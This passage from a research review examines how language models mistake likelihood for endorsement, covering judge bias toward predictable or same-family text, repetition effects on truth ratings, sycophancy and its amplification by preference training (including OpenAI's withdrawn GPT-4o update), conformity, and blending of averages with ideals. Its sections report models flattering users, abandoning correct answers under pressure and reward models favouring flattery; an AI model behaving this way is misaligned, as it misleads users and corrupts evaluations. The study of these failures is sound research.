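| DPO | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.069 | not used |

The stories in an average OLMo-2 pair differed by 0.40 in log-perplexity. The base judge's probability of picking the more predictable story was therefore about 2.3 percentage points higher (0.057 × 0.40), and the final judge's was about 2.8 points higher, so training added only half a point. Zephyr's estimates moved towards less predictable stories. When the researchers recalculated surprise with the judge's own base model, one Zephyr judge moved towards predictable stories, by less than a point.

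These estimates are uncertain because they come from only ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated with 95% confidence that training increased the preference by at most 2.7 points on an average pair. For the 5% of pairs with the largest differences in surprise, that limit is at least a little over 5 points. The data therefore don't rule out that OLMo-2's original preference roughly doubled.

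The researchers also tested the judges' competence by having them compare a story with the same words in random order. Asked which was better, every judge chose the intact story at least 88% of the time. Asked which was more creative, the base judges chose it 95% and 88% of the time, but no trained judge chose it more than 48% of the time. One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, and Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that it treated "creative" as "unusual". After training, the judges' choices about creativity also depended more on length, and those of the final versions depended more on the order of the stories.

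In the main experiment, the two stories in each pair came from different training stages, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to tell apart from a preference for stories by better-trained models. The researchers tried to solve this by having a single Zephyr model write pairs that differed only in predictability. Asking it for an improbable story had no measurable effect. Sampling more randomly made the stories less predictable but damaged some of them. One story describes a map showing a river that has not existed for centuries, then presents the river's absence from the map as a puzzle.

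The two researchers also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, but some of the less predictable ones again made no sense. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable, and preferred the more predictable one in six, so a model judge with the same preference would not necessarily be biased.

The study covers two small model families and one kind of writing. The prompt contained a wording error ("more better" response), but the two judges that the researchers retested with correct wording also passed the competence check. No judge read stories by its own model family, so the experiment doesn't address self-preference. It also measures only what post-training added. OLMo-2's base judge already slightly preferred predictable stories, which must have come from pretraining.

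### Does repetition raise a model's truth ratings?

Repetition raises people's truth ratings, and it should also make a statement more familiar to a language model, because text that has already appeared in the prompt is easier to predict. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by a version of GPT-3. The participants first rated statements such as "The Philippines has a tricameral legislature" for one property, such as interest or truth, and later rated a mixture of old and new statements. In both groups, rating a statement for interest, for example, raised its later truth rating. Ratings of interest, importance and sentiment did not rise in the same way. Truth ratings also did not rise for statements that participants had already rated for truth.

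The result does not hold for all newer models. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) told four small models to act as social media users and showed them five news feeds with four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed. The models then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones, based on about 336,000 ratings.

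| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Gemma was the only model whose ratings rose substantially with repetition and rose most for truth. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on everything, but importance rose more than truth, so Bouleimen and colleagues interpret its increase as a general effect of exposure. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly. The increases for Gemma and Qwen are more than twice the 0.38 points that Henderson and colleagues found in people, but those people had seen each repeated statement only once before.

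Repetition raised Gemma's ratings most for statements it would otherwise have rated as false. According to the fitted equation, a statement that scored 2 when new gained about 1.6 points, while one that scored 6 gained about 0.1. This is worrying for a system that checks claims, because a false statement may appear in many of the documents it reads.

Bouleimen and colleagues did not measure likelihood, but repetition had made the statement familiar text to all four models. Only two raised their truth ratings by much, so familiarity alone doesn't determine a model's judgement of truth. The models were also role-playing as social media users, so some of the effect may come from imitating how such people respond. The other posts in the feed accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statement itself.

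### Where a few points matter

Awuni and colleagues provide the clearest estimate of the effect on ordinary assistant replies. They compared four model families, measuring how much more support a reply gets from a judge of its own family than from the other judges. Comparing judges on the same reply avoids confusing bias with quality. A simpler measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family's replies with its support for other families' replies, made Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote the best replies and Yi the worst. With the corrected measure, Qwen and Yi each gained 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, the gains ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7.

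Replies from a judge's own model family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for other replies. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%. Very roughly, familiarity would then account for four of the 6.7 points. Awuni and colleagues warn that the reduction isn't a causal estimate, since similar training could make a reply both easier for a judge to predict and better by that judge's standards. OLMo-2's base judge showed a preference of a similar order, about two points on an average pair of stories.

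An effect of a few points hardly matters when one reply is clearly better, but it can decide a close contest. In the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, the median gap between neighbours was 1.09 points, and eight of the nine gaps were smaller than 6.7. Leaderboard scores and support from a judge are different quantities, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. In Awuni and colleagues' data, a panel with one judge from the same model family as a candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

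The bias could matter more when a judge's choices serve as training data, because training can magnify a slight preference, whether it comes from a model or a human rater. If a judge picks the more predictable of two equally good replies 54% of the time, DPO with β at 0.1 would in theory multiply the trained model's odds of giving that reply rather than the other by about five.

Developers can reduce the risk by using judges from several families, as Wataoka and colleagues suggest, and by giving less weight to a judge that finds a reply unusually easy to predict. Ohi and colleagues showed the judge eight examples on which it had been especially biased, together with the human scores. For the sentences about facts, this reduced the correlation between likelihood and overrating from 0.17 to 0.02 for Llama 2, but only from 0.38 to 0.32 for GPT-3.5. Both judges also agreed more closely with the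 human scores.

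## How does agreement with the user come to replace the model's own judgement?

Users often reveal what they think before the model answers. The model may then agree with them, even if it would have given a better answer without the hint. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Endorsement here mostly means judging a claim true, although in some experiments it means judging the quality of a poem or an argument.

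One explanation is imitation. People who talk to each other online often share opinions, so once someone has stated a view, agreement is a likely continuation. If imitation is the cause, base models should already be sycophantic, and how sycophantic they are should depend on the kind of conversation the prompt resembles.

Another explanation is that raters may reward replies that agree with the user, so post-training teaches the model to agree. If so, sycophancy should be weak in base models and grow during post-training, and preference data should favour agreement even where the user is wrong. Only imitation is a direct case of likelihood replacing endorsement, because a model trained on approval relies instead on a prediction of what somebody will like.

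### When a model should change its answer

A user's opinion can be good evidence. Suppose a question has two options and a model gives A a probability of 70%. A user who is right about such questions 80% of the time says the answer is B. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of A become (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.58, which is a probability of 37%, so the model should switch to B. If it had started out 99% sure of A, the same remark would leave it 96% sure, so it should keep A. A model that updates reasonably therefore changes uncertain answers more readily than confident ones, and gives more weight to reliable people.

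*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar distinction in its measurements, counting agreement as a failure only if the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A language model first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, contested or refuted, and then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 examples.

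### Do base models agree with the user?

One prompt in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) introduces Alice, a researcher who rejects the claim that most recent work on text generation is on the wrong track, and then asks whether the model accepts the claim. Anthropic's models tended to choose the answer that matched Alice's view. Larger models did so more often, but the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference, and even base models, which had none, showed the tendency. Perez and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating text from sites such as Reddit, which contain many conversations between people with similar views.

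The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) doubted this in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, because nothing in the prompt tells a base model that this particular assistant shares Alice's opinions. When nostalgebraist ran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models, davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%, where 50% would mean that the user's view had no influence. An OpenAI researcher reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which had post-training, were clearly sycophantic.

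The two sides could not find the cause of the difference. Perez suspected that they had calculated agreement differently, but nostalgebraist tried both calculations and got similar results. Restoring a phrase from the original prompt changed the rates by three points at most. Perez also ruled out the possibility that Anthropic's supposed base models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant. One commenter suggested that base-model sycophancy depends heavily on the prompt and the training text, because people mostly agree on some websites and mostly argue on others. We should expect this variation if the models are imitating the text they were trained on.

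In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base model to final release, on multiple-choice questions. For each question they measured the model's lead, the log-odds of its own answer over a particular wrong one. They then added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and measured the push, which is how much the sentence reduced the lead. The model switches to the wrong answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

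Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and the wrong answer suggested by the user 25%. The right answer leads by ln 2, or 0.69, in log probability, so the model changes its answer if the user's remark shifts that gap by 1 toward the wrong answer. If an assistant gives the same two answers 98% and 1%, the lead is 4.58, and even a shift of 4 doesn't change its answer. Counting only changed answers would make the assistant seem less sycophantic, although the user's remark moved it four times as far.

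Every base model already gave a professor's claim more weight than one from a stranger who is usually wrong, though post-training increased the models' leads by a factor of about two to twenty. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of suggestions across four sets of questions, and in 196 of 200 cases the base model and its released descendant ranked the pair the same way. This supports the imitation explanation. But some of the effect arises simply because mentioning an answer makes it more likely, whether or not anyone believes it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

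The results were different in conversation. After the model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, even the low-confidence ones. The post-trained models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. When the user named a wrong alternative instead, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. The post-trained OLMo-2 models gave up all of their highest-confidence answers. This can't be reasonable updating, because a reasonable model would keep the answers it is most confident in.

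Giving way in conversation thus seems to come from post-training, but not necessarily from raters. Tülu-3 gave way most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then made it give way less. OLMo-2 gave way more often after every stage. Yao and colleagues also cite a study in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers under a bare challenge, so the evidence on base models conflicts. Their own main experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter and could not reason first.

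### What raters reward

The best-known evidence for approval comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found four sycophantic behaviours. The assistants gave a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution more favourable feedback if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They often backed down when a user questioned a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the real author when asked.

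To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model used these features to predict which reply people had preferred, and was right for about 71% of new pairs. With everything else equal, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but being truthful also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

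"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The model scored a reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the corrections gave no details, while each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

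Training on these preferences had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' misattributions more often, but it was already sycophantic when this stage began. Using the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced some kinds of sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human preferences and found a weaker pattern. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

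| User's claims | Anthropic's data (HH-RLHF) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement concerns valid claims. Raters are right to reward agreement with these, but a model could still learn that agreement in general is rewarded. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, because voters favoured agreement most strongly in the last row, where the user is wrong. These voters are also the users, and may have been defending their own conduct.

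### How training enlarges a slight preference

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate how optimisation amplifies raters' preference for agreement. They use the same formula for the optimal model that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its replies, and raters prefer endorsement to correction 52.5% of the time, a reward advantage of 0.1. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e (about 2.72), raising the rate to 40%.

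If the starting model had endorsed the belief 0.1% of the time, the same training would have raised the rate to just 0.27%. Preference training can therefore amplify the agreeable replies that a base model has already learned to produce by imitation.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among agreeing replies than among correcting ones. Because the exponential magnifies large rewards, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can make training increase agreement, even if correcting replies have a higher average reward.

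To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the reply with the highest reward from several ordinary replies made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

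Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, since that person may share the mistake. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this conjecture, although the three collections differ in many other ways.

### Flattery in reward models and model judges

Agreement may earn a reward partly through its tone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this by rewriting replies to amplify one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For sycophancy, they added praise and agreement to replies to 100 opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques.

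People chose the flattering version about half the time. Four reward models trained on preference data chose it at a similar rate, but they disagreed with the majority of human raters on 40.6% of the flattery pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time.

The study covered length, lists, jargon and vagueness too. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had preferred the reply with a structured format, such as a list, 65.5% of the time when only one of the two replies had one. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between the five features and a reward model's choices was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. Reward models can evidently turn regularities in their training data into rules that raters wouldn't apply.

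Model judges can also favour agreement because of their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B on scores from a judge that used such instructions. Instructions that promoted the values led to inappropriate agreement on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for instructions that promoted their opposites. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce it. With 20 random values, promoting the value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

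### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce this behaviour. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

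OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had together made the model more sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

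The pre-release checks also relied partly on approval. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

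This is the clearest public example of approval replacing judgement in a widely used product. People who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating replies to their own messages, the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias. But OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of these ratings from that of the other changes, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

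### Does a model that gives way still register the right answer?

A sycophantic model might be unable to tell that the user is wrong, or it might detect the error and agree anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues for the second explanation, based on a study of 12 open models. The study identified the attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, whose output differs most between true and false statements. It also identified the heads whose output differs most between correct and incorrect opinions from a user. In the median model, about two-thirds of the top heads were the same in both cases.

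When Pandey switched off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, the model agreed with users' false beliefs 81% of the time instead of 28%. Its accuracy at judging separate statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. So these heads help the model avoid agreeing with false beliefs, but it can evidently judge facts without them. Despite the paper's title, Pandey claims only that an internal signal distinguishes true statements from false ones, not that the models consciously know or intend anything.

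Research on multiple-choice questions suggests a different sequence. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran the same question with and without a user's wrong opinion. They copied the internal state at one layer from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and checked whether this restored the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, it began to do so around layer 12, but the model did not settle on an answer until after layer 16. On this account, the opinion arrives first and influences which answer the model retrieves, so the model may never retrieve the right one.

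The earlier *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) located the override in the later layers, according to Pandey's summary. The findings may be compatible, because a model could detect that something is wrong with a claim without having retrieved the correct alternative. The form of the pressure also matters. Chen and colleagues found that when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original correct answer.

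Models that reason before answering can fail at the last step. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined the probabilities of the answer letters just after the reasoning ended. In 84% of one class of failures, the correct letter was still the most probable. This evidence comes from likelihood rather than internal activations, and in these failures likelihood was a better guide to the right answer than the model's final reply.

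An internal signal that a claim is false is also different from a signal that the model is about to give way to the user. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for the second kind of signal in eight models and found a usable one only in larger models. In two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the signal ranked a case of giving way above a matched case of holding firm only 55% to 58% of the time, little better than guessing.

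### Following a majority

Models also defer to groups. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people judging the length of lines often accepted an obviously wrong majority view. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people treat others' opinions as evidence, from normative conformity, in which they seek acceptance. Only informational conformity can be a reasonable way to update one's beliefs.

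Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested whether models conform even when a question has no right answer. Six models each played a member of a 20-person meeting that had to choose whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and said that a few colleagues preferred the other. Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often in a named ballot than in an anonymous one, although the colleagues' views were the same. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot, but conformed much more when the prompt also said that the vote would affect its later evaluation.

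Five models also conformed more when the prompt explained that the colleagues had seen the room, which is a good reason to listen to them. Conforming because the ballot is named has no such justification, but it may not come from a wish for acceptance either. People in meetings vote more cautiously when others can see their votes, so a model that imitates people would do the same. Canavan and colleagues found a related effect, in which their unsupervised labelling methods followed the opinion of a character in the prompt.

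### How often current models give way

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,300 messages designed to elicit agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, with some Claude models close to zero. On average, it was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Because the messages were meant to be difficult, these rates don't measure how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use.

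Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. Either explanation could account for this, since a profile of the user makes it easier to predict both what they think and what they would like to hear.

Pressure can also sway a model that works as an agent. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a neutral "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. When the user asserted something false, models reversed a correct judgement in 13% to 27.5% of trials. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so in 18% of trials.

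### What reduces sycophancy, and at what cost

Training can reduce sycophancy without changing how the model represents falsehood. Pandey used DPO to train two small models not to agree with mistaken users, which cut sycophancy by 93% in Mistral 7B and 46% in Gemma 2 2B. The models' internal signal that a statement is wrong stayed about the same. Meta's newer post-training reduced sycophancy tenfold between versions 3.1 and 3.3 of its 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the signal again changed little.

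Chen and colleagues removed most of the sycophantic agreement in a Llama model by switching off a few of the attention heads that carry the user's opinion. The model lost little accuracy on questions that didn't include an opinion. The other two models they tested spread the opinion across more heads. Switching off such heads probably has a hidden drawback, because a model that can't register the user's opinion presumably can't learn from a user who is right.

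Correcting the reward is another option, but it can go too far. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs of replies in which the flattering one was worse. Across all five features, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and general performance hardly changed. But for flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because even before the extra training, the reward models chose flattering replies slightly less often than people did.

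Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the earlier example, the penalty would subtract 0.1 from the reward of every agreeing reply to keep the rate at 20%. They have not tested the penalty in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. A model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for instance by presenting only the facts that favour the user.

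Having the model reason before answering is a less targeted remedy. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that this reduces sycophancy but can also hide it.

Making a model more stubborn would improve its score on many tests, but the larger leads that keep it from abandoning correct answers would also keep it from correcting mistakes. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model should instead keep a firmly held answer when the user objects without giving a reason, trust a credible source more than a discredited one, and yield more easily when it was unsure to begin with. Each behaviour appeared in some of the 13 versions they tested, but no version showed all three.

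## Can a model keep what is common apart from what is good?

A father who asks how much television his son should watch wants to know what is good for the boy, and knowing how much most boys watch won't settle that. Here, endorsing an answer means judging it good, rather than true or popular. Language models learn from text in which people constantly mix statements about what is usual and what is desirable. Models also seem to mix the two in their answers. A likely answer can be mistaken for a good one, and a model's idea of what is good can also change which answers are likely.

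### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume described the underlying problem in 1740, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He noticed that writers on morality start with claims about what is, for instance about God or human affairs, and then suddenly switch to claims about what ought to be. Hume argued that "ought" expresses a new relation, so the writer should explain how it follows from claims that contain only "is".

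One of Hume's examples is an oak whose seed grows into a tree that outgrows and destroys it. The same relations hold when a child murders a parent, since in both cases the offspring destroyed what produced it, but nobody blames the young tree. Hume concluded that the wrongness of murder lies in the disapproval people feel when they think about the act, not in these relations or any other fact about it.

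A model's probabilities are descriptive, so they can't settle on their own what anyone ought to write. Li and colleagues bridge this gap between "is" and "ought" in their endogenous reward by assuming that people write what is good.

A defender of likelihood could appeal to Hume's view that wrongness lies in people's disapproval. Text contains a lot of evidence of that disapproval, because people often write down what they disapprove of. This is a fair point, and it probably explains why models can give sensible moral advice at all. But how often an act appears in text is different from how often people condemn it. Crime novels, for example, are full of murders that few readers would condone. A report that most people approve of something also doesn't establish that they should. A model trained only on the books of a slave-owning society could accurately describe that society's approval of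 slavery, but that approval would not make slavery right.

### What people call normal

Even the words people use for what is common can carry a judgement. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as hours of television watched per day. A third estimated the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount and a third gave a normal amount. The table shows some of the mean answers.

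| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Students who cheat on an exam (%) | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Minutes a doctor runs late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |

Bear and Knobe picked 20 quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ. The normal amount fell between the two for 14 of them, about twice as many as chance would predict. The exceptions include the doctor, whose normal delay was slightly longer than the average one.

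To test whether ideals cause the shift, the researchers invented a hunting tool called a stagnar. Participants saw pictures of 100 stagnars of different lengths, each with a grade for how well it worked. The researchers varied which length earned the best grade. Participants then adjusted a picture to show either a normal stagnar or an average one. Those who made a normal stagnar moved its length towards the best-graded length. Those who made an average one moved it slightly away from that length, so the grades hadn't simply distorted people's memory of the lengths.

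This matters for language models because they learn from sentences people write, such as "three hours of television a day is normal". The writers may give a figure below the true average because they think people should watch less, and a model that learns to predict the sentence may learn that lower figure. Bear and Knobe didn't study text or models, but their result suggests one way ideals can enter a model before any post-training.

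### The average, the ideal and a sample

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues looked for a similar blend in models' answers in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2024), and published a later version as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025). In their main test, they asked three questions about each of 500 quantities in ten domains, each question in a separate conversation. For television, they asked for the average number of hours a person watches in a day in the first question and the ideal number in the second. The third question was "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" They treated the answer to this one as a sample, meaning one draw from the model's distribution of possible amounts.

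They expressed the shift of the sample as a share of the distance from the average to the ideal:

shift = (average − sample) / (average − ideal)

A shift of 0 means the sample equals the average, and a shift of 1 means it equals the ideal. For example, if we treat the normal amount of television reported by Bear and Knobe's participants as the sample, the shift is (4.00 − 3.03) / (4.00 − 2.34), or 0.58.

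GPT-4 answered each question ten times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They left out 10 quantities because the prompts failed and 46 because GPT-4 gave the same value for the average and the ideal. The sample was on the ideal side of the average for 304 of the remaining 444, or 68%, where chance would give 50%. This measures how often the sample moves towards the ideal, not how far.

Comparing base models with assistants helps show where the effect comes from. The table gives the percentage of quantities with a sample on the ideal side.

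| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6 | 77.7 |

Only the smallest Llama 2 base model was within the range of chance. The effect tended to grow with model size. Post-training strengthened it in every pair, but most of the largest model's excess over 50% was already there after pretraining. We would expect this if models learn the blend from human writing. Sivaprasad and colleagues say the origin of these ideals needs more research.

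Part of this result has a simpler explanation. Suppose nine people tell one lie a week and a tenth tells 41. The average is five, but nine of the ten tell fewer, so a faithful sample will usually be below the average. The ideal is below it too, so the sample will seem to lean towards the ideal even though no ideal influenced it. Many quantities that people would like to reduce may have this lopsided distribution. Averaging ten answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

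### An invented hobby

A second experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers chose the distribution themselves. They told GPT-4 about a fictional hobby called glubbing and listed the hours a hundred people spent on it. In the first version, they drew these hours from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. Each number came with a grade from A+ to D−. They then asked the model to "pick a sample number of glubbing hours" or, separately, to report the average.

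The table shows the mean results of this version, with a hundred runs for each way of grading.

| Best grades went to | Reported average | Mean sample |
|---|---|---|
| More hours | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Fewer hours | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Hours near the average | 45.01 | 44.95 |

GPT-4 reported the average almost perfectly every time, so it hadn't misread the numbers. Its samples still shifted towards whichever hours had the better grades, by 8.5 hours downwards but only 1.8 hours upwards. The theory doesn't predict such a difference. When the grades were random or absent, the samples showed no significant shift.

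The model may have been making a sensible guess that someone who lists grades next to the numbers and then asks for a "pick" wants a high-graded one. Sivaprasad and colleagues found that the shift remained when they tried other wordings, and even when they added instructions meant to remove the bias. That makes a misunderstanding less likely, though a prompt full of grades still suggests that grades matter.

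Another possible cause is that assistants are bad at sampling in general. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this failure to post-training. If a model gives nearly the same number every time, the mean of its samples can easily differ from the average it reports. But poor sampling doesn't explain why the samples move towards the ideal, or why base models show the same tendency.

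### Neither a statistic nor a recommendation

These results complicate the idea that likelihood stands for endorsement, because a model's most likely answer may already contain some endorsement. A user could treat an answer that reflected only frequency as a statistic and make the value judgement separately, or treat one that reflected only the ideal as advice. A blend of the two is harder to use, because someone who sees only "36 hours" can't tell whether people typically spend 36 hours glubbing or spend 45 hours when they ought to spend fewer. The model also hasn't weighed any reasons for the ideal, as a person giving considered advice would.

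Sivaprasad and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as a doctor and estimate how many weeks patients with various sets of symptoms would need to recover. For 26 of 35 sets, the estimate differed from the model's own average in the direction of the ideal, which was usually a shorter recovery. A hospital that planned discharges from such estimates could send patients home too early.

A planner can reduce the risk by asking for the average, which GPT-4 reported accurately in the glubbing experiment. This is harder when a model works as an agent, because it makes many choices that nobody has phrased as a question about averages.

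The models' ideals may also be unusual. Across quantities, the shift in the models' samples had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the shift in people's answers. Sivaprasad and colleagues take this as a sign that models' values don't match people's. But the shift measures how strongly an ideal pulls on the answer, so the correlation shows only that the pull is strong for different quantities in models than in people. A model could agree with people about the ideal amount of television and still give that ideal more or less weight than they do.

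### When approval is only information

Approval doesn't always influence what models recommend. In *Exploit or conform*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) asked three open models to advise a user in the Snowdrift game, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gains $2.25. If only one does, that player gains $1.50 and the other gains $3. If neither does, both get nothing. The prompt also gave the percentage of the community that believed cooperating was good.

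When the prompt didn't say why the community's moral view should matter, the models generally recommended cooperation less often as more of the community approved of it. This makes sense for a player who only wants money. If the other player has an 80% chance of cooperating, cooperating earns $2.10 on average and defecting earns $2.40. Defecting earns more whenever that chance is above two-thirds. With the plainest prompt, the models cooperated least when between 65% and 90% of the community approved, as if they had used the community's moral view to predict the other player's move.

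When the prompt added that the user cared about conforming to the community and being consistent as well as about money, the trend reversed and cooperation generally rose with approval. So the same statement about what people consider good can serve as a forecast or as a reason to act, depending on what the prompt says the user values. The models could apply this distinction when the prompt made it explicit. Canavan and colleagues' unsupervised methods were not given the distinction, and many were almost as confident about political value judgements as about mathematics.

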